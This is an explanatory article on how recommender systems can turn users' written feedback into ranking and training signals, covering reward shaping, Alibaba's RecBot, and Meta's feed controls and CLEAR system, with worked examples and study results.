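# Turning Natural-Language Feedback into Training Signals for Recommender Systems

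## What recommenders optimise and what reward shaping changes

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, such as posts in a social feed, films on a streaming service or products in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query, and it learns what to show mainly from behaviour such as clicks, likes, purchases and watch time. Users can also describe what they want in words ("less outrage, more local news"), but for most of their history these systems had no way to use such feedback. Large language models make it usable because they can interpret free text and judge items against it. How much the feedback can change depends on what the recommender maximises and where in the system the feedback enters.

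### From catalogue to feed

Many commercial recommenders share a design that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes in simplified form. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Retrieval, or candidate generation, then cuts a catalogue of up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Ranking scores each candidate, and the top scorers make up the feed, often after a re-ranking pass that compares items with one another to keep the feed varied. X (formerly Twitter) is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version and found that each time a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, both from accounts the user follows and from others.

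The ranking score is usually a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write it as

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

where u is the user, i is the item, each fₖ is one signal and wₖ is the weight on that signal. Most signals are predicted probabilities: how likely this user is to like this item, reply to it, share it or hide it. Stray and colleagues define engagement as the set of ordinary user behaviours that designers think correlate with value to someone, whether the user, the platform or another party. A system that ranks by the predicted probability of such behaviours is, in the industry's phrase, optimising for engagement.

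X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for a share by copied link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of its action, which X's engineers had to explain a day later, after people began concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested" scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057.

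Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the formula's probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while its weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Platforms typically set the weights using A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. They also revise the weights. For example, X's reply weight was 13.5 in the 2023 code and 5 in the August 2026 release.

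The sum also has a property that Li and Gao call fungibility, meaning that any predicted reaction can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. A post that nobody will answer thoughtfully can therefore still rank high on likes alone. In their simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility sources and sometimes increased it. A gate that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce that advantage. Language feedback is subject to the same problem. If a platform adds "no war films" to the sum as one more signal, a strong enough predicted like can outweigh it, and the user may still be shown a war film.

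### What a click leaves out

Suppose a user taps "not interested" on an angry video about a town council. The user may have disliked the topic, the creator or the tone, or may have seen five such videos already that day. The tap is the same in all four cases. The recommender can only downrank whatever the video has in common with other videos that similar users rejected, so a user who likes local politics but hates shouting may well see less local politics.

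*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training. In its example, a reader's history consists of fantasy and adventure books. One recommender offers finance titles and another offers fantasy novels the reader has already finished. Both get the same low reward, although the first should change genre and the second should stay in the genre but offer unread books. Because the reward is only a number, each has to find its correction by trial and error. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that like and dislike buttons are too coarse to show which attribute of an item caused the dissatisfaction.

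Some of the ambiguity comes from how researchers and engineers process the data. Most apps have separate actions for flagging an item as unwanted and reporting it as harmful, and a low rating may mean only that a film disappointed. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) notes that many studies treat any rating under 3 out of 5 as marking unwanted or harmful content, and that KuaiRand seems to be the only public dataset that distinguishes these signals. Users could give more detail through existing controls, but Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use "see less often" buttons and that the buttons often don't work.

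In a written complaint, a user can name the attribute. "Too sweet for my taste", an example from *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026), identifies what is wrong and which way to correct it, which a pattern of unclicked desserts can't do reliably. "Less outrage, more local news" gives a direction for each of two attributes that were combined in the council video.

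### Reward, policy and two training methods

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase its total reward. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines its terms for recommendation. The state is the system's current record of the user, typically the sequence of items so far. An action is recommending an item. The reward is a number computed from the user's response, such as the fraction of a video watched or a star rating. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts it to increase the discounted total R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the next response counts, which is roughly the case for a ranker that sorts items by score without considering later responses.

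In the systems described in later sections, the policy is often a language model that generates the identifier of the next item. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce recorded examples, and then apply one of two methods.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several candidates for the same user, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Candidates above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If one of four candidates earns 1 and the others 0, the adjusted rewards are about +1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

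Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, without using a numeric reward. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Rewards often come late, and a learner that gets nothing on the way to a distant goal may wander for a long time before reaching it. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping, which is easy to get wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner earned reward for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point,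 collecting the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of hint that is immune to this. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a guess at how promising that state is. For each move from s to the next state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The policy that was best before is then still best. The reason is that the terms cancel. Whatever a learner gains by entering a promising state, it pays back on leaving, so a circle earns nothing. Over a whole episode, with the potential of the end state set to zero, all that survives is −Φ of the starting state, and that amount is the same for every policy.

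For example, suppose a recommender fills two slots in a session, with discount factor γ = 0.9. It can take a local-news path, which gives engagement rewards of 2 and then 4, or an outrage path, which gives 3 and then 5. The user has asked for less outrage and more local news, and an engineer tries to honour this by setting the potential to 1 at the start, 6 after a local item, and 0 after an outrage item or at the end.

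| | Local-news path | Outrage path |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement rewards | 2, then 4 | 3, then 5 |
| Discounted total | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 | 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 |
| Shaping term F | 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4, then 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 − 1 = −1, then 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Shaped rewards | 6.4, then −2 | 2, then 5 |
| Discounted total | 6.4 − 1.8 = 4.6 | 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 |

After the first slot, the local path leads by 6.4 to 2, but the second slot erases that lead. Shaping has lowered both totals by exactly 1, the potential of the starting state, so the outrage path still scores 1.9 higher. No other choice of potentials would have helped the user.

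Potential-based shaping is useful when the original reward is right and learning is merely slow. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. A user's request encoded this way would therefore be a first guess about engagement, and learning from the user's clicks would gradually override it. In a ranker with γ = 0, the request would not change the order of the feed at all, because F reduces to −Φ(s), which is the same for every candidate.

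### Shaping that changes the best policy on purpose

Work on recommenders uses the phrase "reward shaping" more freely. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, apply it to re-estimating a user's reward for an item from the responses of the most similar users, and the method they build on also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and adds a term that favours variety. None of this takes the form of a difference of potentials. With language feedback the departure is deliberate. Carroll and colleagues add the user's request r to the score as a signal of its own:

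score(u, i, r) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i) + w_control · v(u, i, r)

Here v is an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request, and w_control sets how much weight the request gets relative to engagement. The aim is to produce a different feed, because the user complained about the one with the most predicted engagement.

If we replace the potentials in the two-slot example with a plain bonus of 2 for every local item, with no repayment, the local path earns 4 and then 6. Its discounted total of 9.4 beats the outrage path's 7.5. Without a bonus, the local path trails by 1.9, and each point of bonus adds 1.9 to its total, so a bonus of 0.9 changes nothing while a bonus of 1.1 replaces both recommendations. In real catalogues, which have many items, the change is more gradual, but someone still has to choose the weight and the scale. Carroll and colleagues got worse results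 when they added v directly to the engagement score than when they ranked the films by each measure and combined the ranks. They suspect that the two scores were spread out too differently for a plain sum to balance them.

A loose bonus doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse of its theorem, that without further assumptions about the problem, any added reward that lacks the potential form (beyond a mere rescaling) may make a worse policy optimal. A badly chosen Φ in strict shaping wastes training time but leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a badly chosen term in a loose bonus becomes part of the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball, where the accumulated bonus for touching it can outweigh the reward for scoring.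 A feed can fail in the same way if its "local news" term in practice measures how often a post mentions the town's name, because the recommender will then promote estate agents' posts that repeat the name.

Reward shaping therefore works only if the added term is faithful, meaning that it rises and falls with what the user would endorse on reflection. No theorem guarantees this, so it depends on how well the system collects the request, interprets it and scores items against it, and someone has to check that the term is faithful.

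### Three places where feedback can act

Feedback can act at serving time, when the system assembles a feed, without changing the trained models. The w_control term works this way once a model for v exists. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) uses a written summary of the user's taste, and deleting a concept from the summary shifts the recommendations. *CLEAR* (2026), which represents viewers' interests as natural-language phrases, offers some evidence from a live product, Instagram Reels. Among viewers with at least one declared interest, recommendations attributed to the interests had a like rate of 11.55%, against 9.90% for other recommendations, though viewers also skipped them more and watched them for less time. Changes at serving time are quick, personal and easy to undo. What they can affect depends on the stage where they apply, since a request that affects only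 ranking cannot surface local news that retrieval never fetched.

Feedback can also enter the reward during training. The reward that the policy learns to increase can include a judge model's verdict on each candidate, or a model's prediction of how the user would answer a satisfaction survey. This can change which items the recommender proposes, even for users who never wrote any feedback. It also makes small errors in the added term matter more, because the policy searches for high-scoring items throughout training. Some systems train with language without adding it to the reward. Chen and colleagues use simulated written feedback to help their policy find better candidates, but the reward still depends on matching the item the user interacted with next.

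The remaining route is to use the feedback to change the model's weights directly. These weights are the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, not the wₖ of the score. Developers turn the feedback into examples, such as a corrected recommendation for supervised fine-tuning or a preferred and a rejected item for DPO, and the model learns from these without an explicit reward. The result needs no extra computation when the feed loads. But many users share one set of weights, so one person's "less outrage" either is outweighed by everyone else's examples or changes other people's feeds too. Withdrawing it later may require retraining.

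## Collecting feedback and turning sentences into structured preferences

A platform has to collect feedback and convert it into a form that a program can compare with items before any part of the recommender can use it. Both steps can lose information. The available controls limit what people can express, and the program that reads a comment has to resolve whatever the user left vague.

### Ways to comment on a feed

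Buttons are the oldest way to collect feedback. Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as of March 2026, includes "Interested" and "Not interested" for recommended posts, an X that hides a post and trains the system to show fewer like it, and a 30-day snooze for suggested posts. A tap takes almost no effort, but its effect is limited. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a post and others like it, and the user has no say in which posts count as alike.

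These taps are also scarce. Meta (2022) trained on "Show more" and "Show less" but had orders of magnitude fewer of these taps than likes and other interactions. People used the buttons intermittently, and some never did. Some users liked a post and then asked to see fewer like it, which Meta took as a possible sign that they had seen enough of that kind. A user can like one post and still want fewer similar posts in the feed, so the two signals don't necessarily conflict.

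Some controls accept words but match them literally. Meta's Hidden Words setting hides posts containing terms on the user's list. The company gives the example of a vegetarian who lists "meat", "steak" and "carnivore diet", but that list would presumably also hide a post captioned "how I gave up steak". Another setting turns off recommendations of political content, meaning posts potentially related to governments, elections or certain social issues. Neither setting helps someone who wants calm coverage of the town council. Calm and angry videos both mention the council in their captions, so listing "council" would hide both, and the political setting would probably remove both too.

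Suggested reasons ("seen too often", "don't like this creator") resolve some of the ambiguity with one more tap, but only if the user's reason is listed. Free text lets users give any reason, though it takes more effort to write and a program has to interpret it. Speaking is easier than typing, but a transcribed complaint is as hard to interpret as a typed one, and transcription adds errors.

Users can also describe a feed in advance instead of reacting to one. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, lets people create custom feeds from chosen topics or accounts. Researchers at Princeton University have built a feed-building system called Bonsai, and Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026) contrasts this kind of research with feeds designed to keep users engaged. A complaint can be much shorter than a description written in advance, which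 has to cover everything that matters to the user, because a complaint refers to what is on the screen. If the screen is full of short skirts, "longer than these" is a usable request. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction between their typed feed commands and conversational recommenders, which question the user in a separate window and suit people who already know what they are shopping for. People who are browsing often work out their preferences by seeing items they dislike.

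### What Meta's apps accepted by late 2026

In February 2026, Threads began accepting feed requests written as ordinary posts. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed too. Meta's examples are seeing more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television show the user hasn't caught up on. PPC Land noted that these uses concern the moment more than long-term preferences. The time limit is about right for a basketball game, but someone with a lasting preference, such as seeing less outrage, would have to post a new public request every three days.

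Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) announced a second control in June, a personal setting called "Your Algo". Quartz (2026) reported that only the user can see these requests and that each lasts one, three or seven days. This solves the problem of requests being public, but they still expire.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" control, described in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) and updates to that post, starts from the profile Instagram has already inferred. It shows an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape the user's recommendations, and the user can type in topics to see more or less of. *CLEAR* is the system behind this control. The control opened on the Reels tab in December 2025 and reached the Explore tab in April 2026 and the main feed in June. In the main feed, a label such as "From Running" marks a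 post recommended because of one of these interests. Because users can see the profile, they can correct a wrong guess without first having to infer it from bad recommendations. But they have to find the control first, and Social Media Today reported that Instagram was looking for ways to make more people aware of it.

The control accepts only topics, such as "rescue dogs". In Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, a reporter asked for "posts from people I follow" and got the message "no results found". *ফেইসবুক ফিড অপছন্দ?* (2026), a Bengali news report, adds that the Instagram version also had no way to reduce the number of ads.

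Following an account is already a stated preference that a computer can read without a language model, so difficulty of interpretation can't explain the first of these refusals. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged in a post quoted by Engadget that following had "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape the main feed once recommendations took over. He attributed this to friends moving their personal moments to stories and private messages, which left a gap that recommendations filled. Users can switch to a separate feed of followed accounts, but they can't ask for a different balance in the main one.

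Mosseri also said that Instagram was working on supporting requests about people, "moods or vibes" and content types. Until then, if a user asks for "less outrage, more local news", Instagram can act only on the request for local news, because outrage is a mood rather than a topic.

Facebook's version, launched on 13 October 2026, allows more free text. Hutchinson, in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026), reported that users can add or remove topics or write what they want in their own words. After a user taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. The tap takes little effort, and the question collects more detail while the post is still fresh in the user's mind. The control had not reached everyone by mid-October, according to the Bengali report.

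Neither the Dear Algo announcement nor Instagram's explains how much weight a request gets relative to predicted engagement, or what happens when two requests conflict. A shopping system is the best source for that level of detail.

### How RecBot reads a command

Tang and colleagues at Alibaba and two Chinese universities built RecBot for the home page of a large Asian shopping platform. Shoppers type commands directly into the feed. One language-model component, the Parser, turns each command into a structured profile, and another, the Planner, chooses tools that rescore the products.

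The Parser takes three inputs: the current feed Rₜ, the new command cₜ and the old profile Pₜ. The feed is there because commands refer to it, and the old profile because shoppers rarely repeat everything they have already asked for. The output is a new profile with a positive and a negative half:

Pₜ₊₁ = {P⁺, P⁻}

P⁺ lists attributes the user wants, and P⁻ lists attributes the user wants to avoid. Earlier systems focused on P⁺, but about 57% of commands on the live platform were negative and 43% were positive.

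Each half then splits into hard constraints and soft inclinations. A program can check a hard constraint, such as "under $50", by comparing an attribute with a rule. A soft inclination, such as "prefer romantic movies", needs a judgement about meaning.

The distinction between hard and soft constraints depends on what the system can check rather than how strongly the user feels. In the team's film experiments, release date is a hard constraint and genre is a soft one, so even a firm "no war films" would count only as an inclination. With prices, the opposite can happen, and a flexible request can become a strict limit. In an example from the live platform, a shopper who has asked for a long, light-blue skirt gives a budget of "around 200". A hard constraint is the natural choice because the program can check a price exactly, but "around" has no exact bounds. If the Parser sets the limit at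 200, an ideal skirt at 205 will never appear.

### Three rules for updating the profile

The Parser also has to decide what a new command does to the old profile. It chooses among three rules:

- **Preserve.** If the user is satisfied or makes a neutral remark, the profile stays as it is: Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ.
- **Integrate.** If the command adds something compatible, the Parser extracts the new preferences and merges them with the old: Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ ⊕ Extract(cₜ). The merge operator ⊕ handles hard constraints and soft inclinations separately.
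- **Resolve.** If the command contradicts the profile, the Parser rewrites the conflicting entries and leaves the rest alone: Pₜ₊₁ = Resolve(Pₜ, cₜ, Rₜ). Phrases such as "instead of" and "no longer interested in" are its cues.

The skirt shopper's colour, budget and later "Don't want floral dresses" are all additions, so integration applies. Preservation applies to "Perfect, I love this long dress!" If the shopper had written "white instead of blue", resolution would have changed the colour and kept the length and the budget.

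Because the profile summarises everything so far, the language model doesn't have to process the whole conversation at every turn, which saves time and computation. But the Parser never receives the user's earlier sentences again, so if it misinterprets one, the mistake stays in the profile until a later command contradicts it. The rules also never remove a preference because of its age. Threads has the opposite problem, since it drops even the requests that users meant to last.

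### Four tools that rescore the catalogue

With the new profile in hand, the Planner calls whichever of four tools the profile requires. The **Filter** applies the hard constraints to the set of candidates I and leaves a smaller set I′:

I′ = {i ∈ I : C⁺(i) = 1 and C⁻(i) = 0}

C⁺(i) is 1 if item i meets every positive hard constraint, and C⁻(i) is 1 if the item breaks any negative one. Items that fail either test effectively score minus infinity.

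The **Matcher** scores the remaining items against the positive preferences:

s_match(i) = α · s_sem(i) + (1 − α) · s_aia(i)

The first part, s_sem, measures how close the item's description is in meaning to the user's preferences. An embedding model turns each into a list of numbers, and s_sem is the cosine similarity of the two lists. The second part, s_aia, accounts for past behaviour. It uses the request as a query over the items the user has interacted with, so a request for a long skirt draws mostly on relevant items and less on items like phone chargers. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts.

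The **Attenuator** subtracts points for similarity to what the user wants to avoid:

s_atten(i) = −β · sim(i, P⁻)

Here sim is again cosine similarity, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping negative preferences separate helps because embedding models tend to handle negation poorly. The embedding of "no floral dresses" can be close to those of floral dresses, so it is safer to embed "floral" and penalize similarity to it.

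The **Aggregator** adds the two scores, and the items with the highest totals make up the next feed:

s_final(i) = s_match(i) + s_atten(i)

RecBot therefore excludes any item that violates a hard constraint, however appealing the item is otherwise. A soft inclination is one term in a sum, so other terms can offset it, which is the fungibility problem Li and Gao found in X's formula.

### One complaint, two feeds

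Suppose a video feed used the same design, and one user's profile contained a single soft preference, for local news. The feed shows a video of councillors shouting at each other, and the user types "Enough of these council fights".

The complaint belongs among the negative soft preferences, but the Parser must also record what the user wants to avoid. It could reasonably record a topic, "town council", or a tone, "angry argument". Both are compatible with an interest in local news, so the Parser integrates whichever one it records. The table applies both readings to three candidate videos, with invented scores and β set to 1.

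| Video | Match with "local news" | Similarity to "town council" | Similarity to "angry argument" | Final score, topic reading | Final score, tone reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explainer on the council's budget | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Parents shouting about a school closure | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A new bakery opens | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Under the topic reading, the shouting parents rank first and the council explainer last, and the tone reading reverses this order. If the user meant the tone but the system applies the topic reading, it will show them more of the shouting they complained about.

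The video on the screen has both attributes, so the current feed doesn't show which one the user dislikes, but the user's history might. Someone who regularly watches calm council meetings to the end is probably objecting to the fights. But RecBot gives the history to the Planner and not to the Parser, so the Parser has already interpreted the feedback before the system uses the history.

The system could hedge by giving each reading half the penalty. The bakery would then rank first with about 0.53, ahead of the explainer at 0.40 and the parents at 0.30. Hedging favours items that are inoffensive under every reading, but these may not please anyone very much. Asking the user "the council, or the arguing?" would resolve the ambiguity with one tap, and Facebook's follow-up questions could be used for this.

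A third reading is that the user has had enough for today. RecBot's profile has no field for this, although a user could express it exactly with a one-day request on Threads.

### Tests with simulated shoppers

Tang and colleagues first tested RecBot offline, on data from Amazon's book section, the film-rating dataset MovieLens and the shopping site Taobao. The language model GPT-4.1 simulated a user looking for a target item, which was the item a real user had interacted with next. It gave feedback without naming the target, and RecBot passed if the target appeared among its top five recommendations.

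There were three scenarios. In the first, the shopper described the target fully in a single command. In the second, the shopper started out vague and had up to five rounds to refine the request. The third added a change of mind, with the shopper pursuing a randomly chosen decoy before turning to the real target in round three. These are the pass rates on Taobao, where InteRecAgent is an earlier recommender built around a language model:

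| System | One full command | Up to five rounds | Five rounds with a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| InteRecAgent | 15.7% | 18.4% | 16.9% |
| RecBot with Qwen3-14B | 29.6% | 35.1% | 20.4% |
| RecBot with fine-tuned Qwen3-14B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 25.6% |
| RecBot with GPT-4.1 | 39.3% | 41.1% | 22.9% |

RecBot performed best in every scenario, and it also beat InteRecAgent on books and films. In ablation tests on the book data, the version that only compared item descriptions with positive preferences did worst on most measures. Adding the user's history improved results considerably, and adding the Filter improved them further.

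With GPT-4.1, one complete command worked almost as well as five rounds of gradual refinement, so users who can say exactly what they want save a lot of effort. When the shopper changed their mind, the pass rate fell from 41.1% to 22.9%. Part of that drop comes from the set-up, because the shopper spends the first rounds looking for the wrong item and has fewer left for the right one. Leftover preferences from those early rounds may also contribute, which would be a fault in the resolve rule.

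The results also show that matching a request is different from finding the product the shopper wants, since many products can fit the same description. With one full command, the top ten items from the GPT-4.1 version covered 89.4% of the target's attributes on average, but the target reached the top five only 39.3% of the time.

The fine-tuned version matters most in practice, because GPT-4.1 was too expensive to run for every shopper and raised privacy concerns. The team used distillation: GPT-4.1 played both the shopper and the recommender in simulated conversations, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B was trained to reproduce the resulting profiles and tool choices. Qwen3-14B sometimes outperformed GPT-4.1, for example scoring 33.5% against 26.0% on film conversations in which the user changed their mind.

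But the shoppers in these tests are simulated, and in the GPT-4.1 version the same model generates and interprets the commands. It may well interpret its own phrasing more accurately than a real person's. The fine-tuned student has a related weakness because it was trained on commands that no real user wrote. The live test addresses whether RecBot works with real shoppers.

### Three months on a live home page

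The team compared RecBot with the existing system in a three-month A/B test on the platform's home page. The average changes were small:

| Measure | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback frequency | −0.71% | Dissatisfaction |
| Variety of categories shown | +0.88% | Diversity of the feed |
| Variety of categories clicked | +1.44% | Diversity of engagement |
| Page views | +0.56% | Engagement |
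| Additions to shopping carts | +1.28% | Intent to buy |
| Total value of sales | +1.40% | Revenue |

The published averages have no confidence intervals. On a platform this large, a 1.4% increase in sales is worth a great deal of money, which helps explain why the company deployed the system fully. The increase is weaker evidence that users got what they asked for. People may spend more because the feed suits them better, or because it shows them more expensive products.

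Tang and colleagues group the two diversity measures with negative feedback under user experience, but a wider range of categories is good only for users who want one. Of the six measures, only negative feedback comes close to measuring satisfaction. It still measures just the absence of complaints, and shoppers were not surveyed about whether they were happier.

The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. In the breakdown by how often users had complained before, the comparison group chose complaints from a list, while RecBot's users typed theirs. Typing is more work, so complaints may have fallen partly because some users didn't bother to make them.

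In that breakdown, complaints fell by 2.4% to 3.3% among users with low to moderately high rates of past complaints, but rose by 1.6% among those with 100 to 200 past complaints. Tang and colleagues call this last group chronically dissatisfied and suggest that better recommendations alone won't satisfy them. Overall, complaints fell by only 0.71%. If both analyses counted complaints in the same way, the heaviest complainers would have to account for roughly half of all complaints to bring the average down that far.

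A separate evaluation measured how often RecBot did what users asked, across about 180,000 live interactions. A case counted as a success only if the next feed met the user's requirements completely. The success rate was 88.9% as rated by human experts and 87.5% as rated by a judge model, a version of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on expert ratings. The two ratings matched in 96.5% of cases. Much of that agreement reflects the high success rate, since always answering "success" would have matched the experts in 88.9% of cases. The judge model still made about two-thirds fewer errors than that baseline.

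A success rate of 88.9% means that about one command in nine failed. Experts judged success by their own reading of commands they hadn't written. If a user asked for an end to council fights and got a feed of shouting parents instead, a strict rater could mark the command as a success, even though the user would probably complain again.

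## Keeping a user's correction in force

Even when a recommender interprets a request correctly, the feed may change only briefly or not at all. Later clicks can override the request, retrieval can fail to find matching items, and matching items can rank below familiar ones. Meta built *CLEAR*, the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm", to address all three problems, and published unusually detailed measurements of its results in October 2026.

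### How an accepted request gets lost

Users noticed years ago that their corrections didn't last. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a 2022 audit of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, included a randomised experiment on the site's feedback buttons. "Not interested" prevented 11% of recommendations similar to a video the user had rejected, and "Don't recommend channel", the most effective control, prevented 43%. Similar videos resurfaced over the following months, and one participant complained that the algorithm "seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long".

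*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used automated TikTok accounts to test how later behaviour affects a correction. Each account first built up an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by watching every video it received on the topic. In a preliminary experiment, cooking then made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". But when accounts stopped marking a topic "Not Interested" and began watching it again, the topic came back in 5 of 15 runs, meaning that they received significantly more of it than matched accounts that kept using the button. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs.

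A recommender arguably should respond when someone returns to a topic, since people change their minds. But a person who is trying to avoid betting videos may give in one evening, and watch time alone doesn't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. Real people are also less single-minded than these accounts, so the relapse rates may not apply to them.

The retrieval problem exists because a reranker can only reorder the items it receives. In tests for *Decision4Rec* (2026), a trained recommender gave the reranker its 30 top-ranked items, which included the item the user chose next for only 11.9% to 23.4% of users, depending on the dataset. A request for an unfamiliar topic is presumably harder still to meet, because the recommender has less behaviour to work from.

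Even if retrieval finds something new, the ranker may place it too low to be seen. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Google used a language model to summarise each user's existing interests and suggest new ones. Videos retrieved for the new interests received 40.91% fewer impressions than videos for existing interests, yet viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when shown. Part of the higher watch rate could be a selection effect, since a ranker that scores new topics low would show only their strongest videos.

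Rankers may also fail to recognise what a user has asked for. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system that accepts written preferences. The production ranker's own predictions did not reflect those preferences. The 90th percentile of the predicted chance of a "Show less" tap was 0.208 for posts that matched the user's preferences and 0.199 for posts that didn't. The two values are almost the same, and the one for matching posts should have been lower. Giving users more specific feedback buttons led to more taps but did not significantly reduce dismissals or dislikes. With the full system, which also retrieves and reranks posts, dislikes fell by 2.74%.

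### Checking guesses against history

The profile in *CLEAR* contains both interests that a language model inferred and interests the user stated, and the system applies different rules to each.

Inferred interests need checking because a language model can write a plausible profile that the user's history doesn't support. In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on inferring interests and found that they had trouble counting likes, skips and other signals and attributing them correctly. Meta therefore adds a separate step, called grounding, that searches the user's history for events supporting a proposed interest such as "watercolour painting". One matcher compares content, and another looks at which items tend to be engaged with by the same people. The system keeps an inferred interest only if at least three events support it. Two phrases supported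 by the same events are probably duplicates for that user.

Compared with no minimum, requiring at least three events to retain an interest raised the share of retained interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that the system retained from 46.2% to 28.7%. A language model wrote the reference profiles, so these figures measure agreement with another model rather than with users. The trade-off still seems reasonable if users can add missing interests themselves.

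Meta also asked users directly. In a review of the live display, 393 people rated 7,261 interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. That is about 18 ratings per person, so the sample is less varied than the larger number suggests. The reasons for rejecting the rest are informative:

| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Viewed the content without personal interest | 41% |
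| Interest was only passing | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
| Other | about 9% |

Grounding can't catch the largest group, because the user did watch those videos. It can show that someone's history supports an interest, but not that the person wants more of it. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a survey of thousands of users. Over 80% said a generated label described a group of their watched videos very or extremely closely, but 71% expressed strong interest in seeing more on the topic.

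### Giving the user's edits precedence

*CLEAR* stores the user's additions and removals separately from the model's output and gives them precedence. An inferred interest can expire as its support fades, but an explicit addition stays until the user changes it. If the user removes an interest, later inference can't restore it, no matter how many matching videos they watch.

Other profiles contain only guesses about a user's interests. *RECAP* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds such a profile for the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, entirely from viewing behaviour. Interests that don't recur lose strength, and the system removes weak, stale ones when space runs out. This is a sensible way to manage guesses, but if a platform stored requests in the same profile, a request for local news would fade whenever the user stopped watching local news, even if they stopped because the recommender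 no longer showed any.

Additions also skip the grounding test. Someone who took up painting yesterday has no painting videos in their history, so a three-event rule would reject the interest when the user most needs to state it. The user's edits override the model's guesses, but additions must still pass Meta's policy checks, and the interface shows an error if one fails.

### Finding matching videos and getting them seen

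Once an interest such as "painting" is in a user's profile, *CLEAR* still has to find videos that match it, and it looks for candidates in four ways. Lexical retrieval uses the interest's label and rewrites tailored to the user as text queries. Behavioural retrieval starts from the events in the user's history that support the interest and looks for related videos that are also on topic. Embedding retrieval finds videos whose embeddings are close to that of the interest. Finally, a generative model proposes candidates for that user and interest.

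For a new interest, the text and embedding routes provide the first videos, and behavioural retrieval can contribute once the user has watched some. Candidates that pass a topic check then join the ordinary pool for ranking, where a temporary boost helps them compete while the ranker has little evidence about the new interest. To guarantee placement, the system can also reserve a few top positions for recently declared interests.

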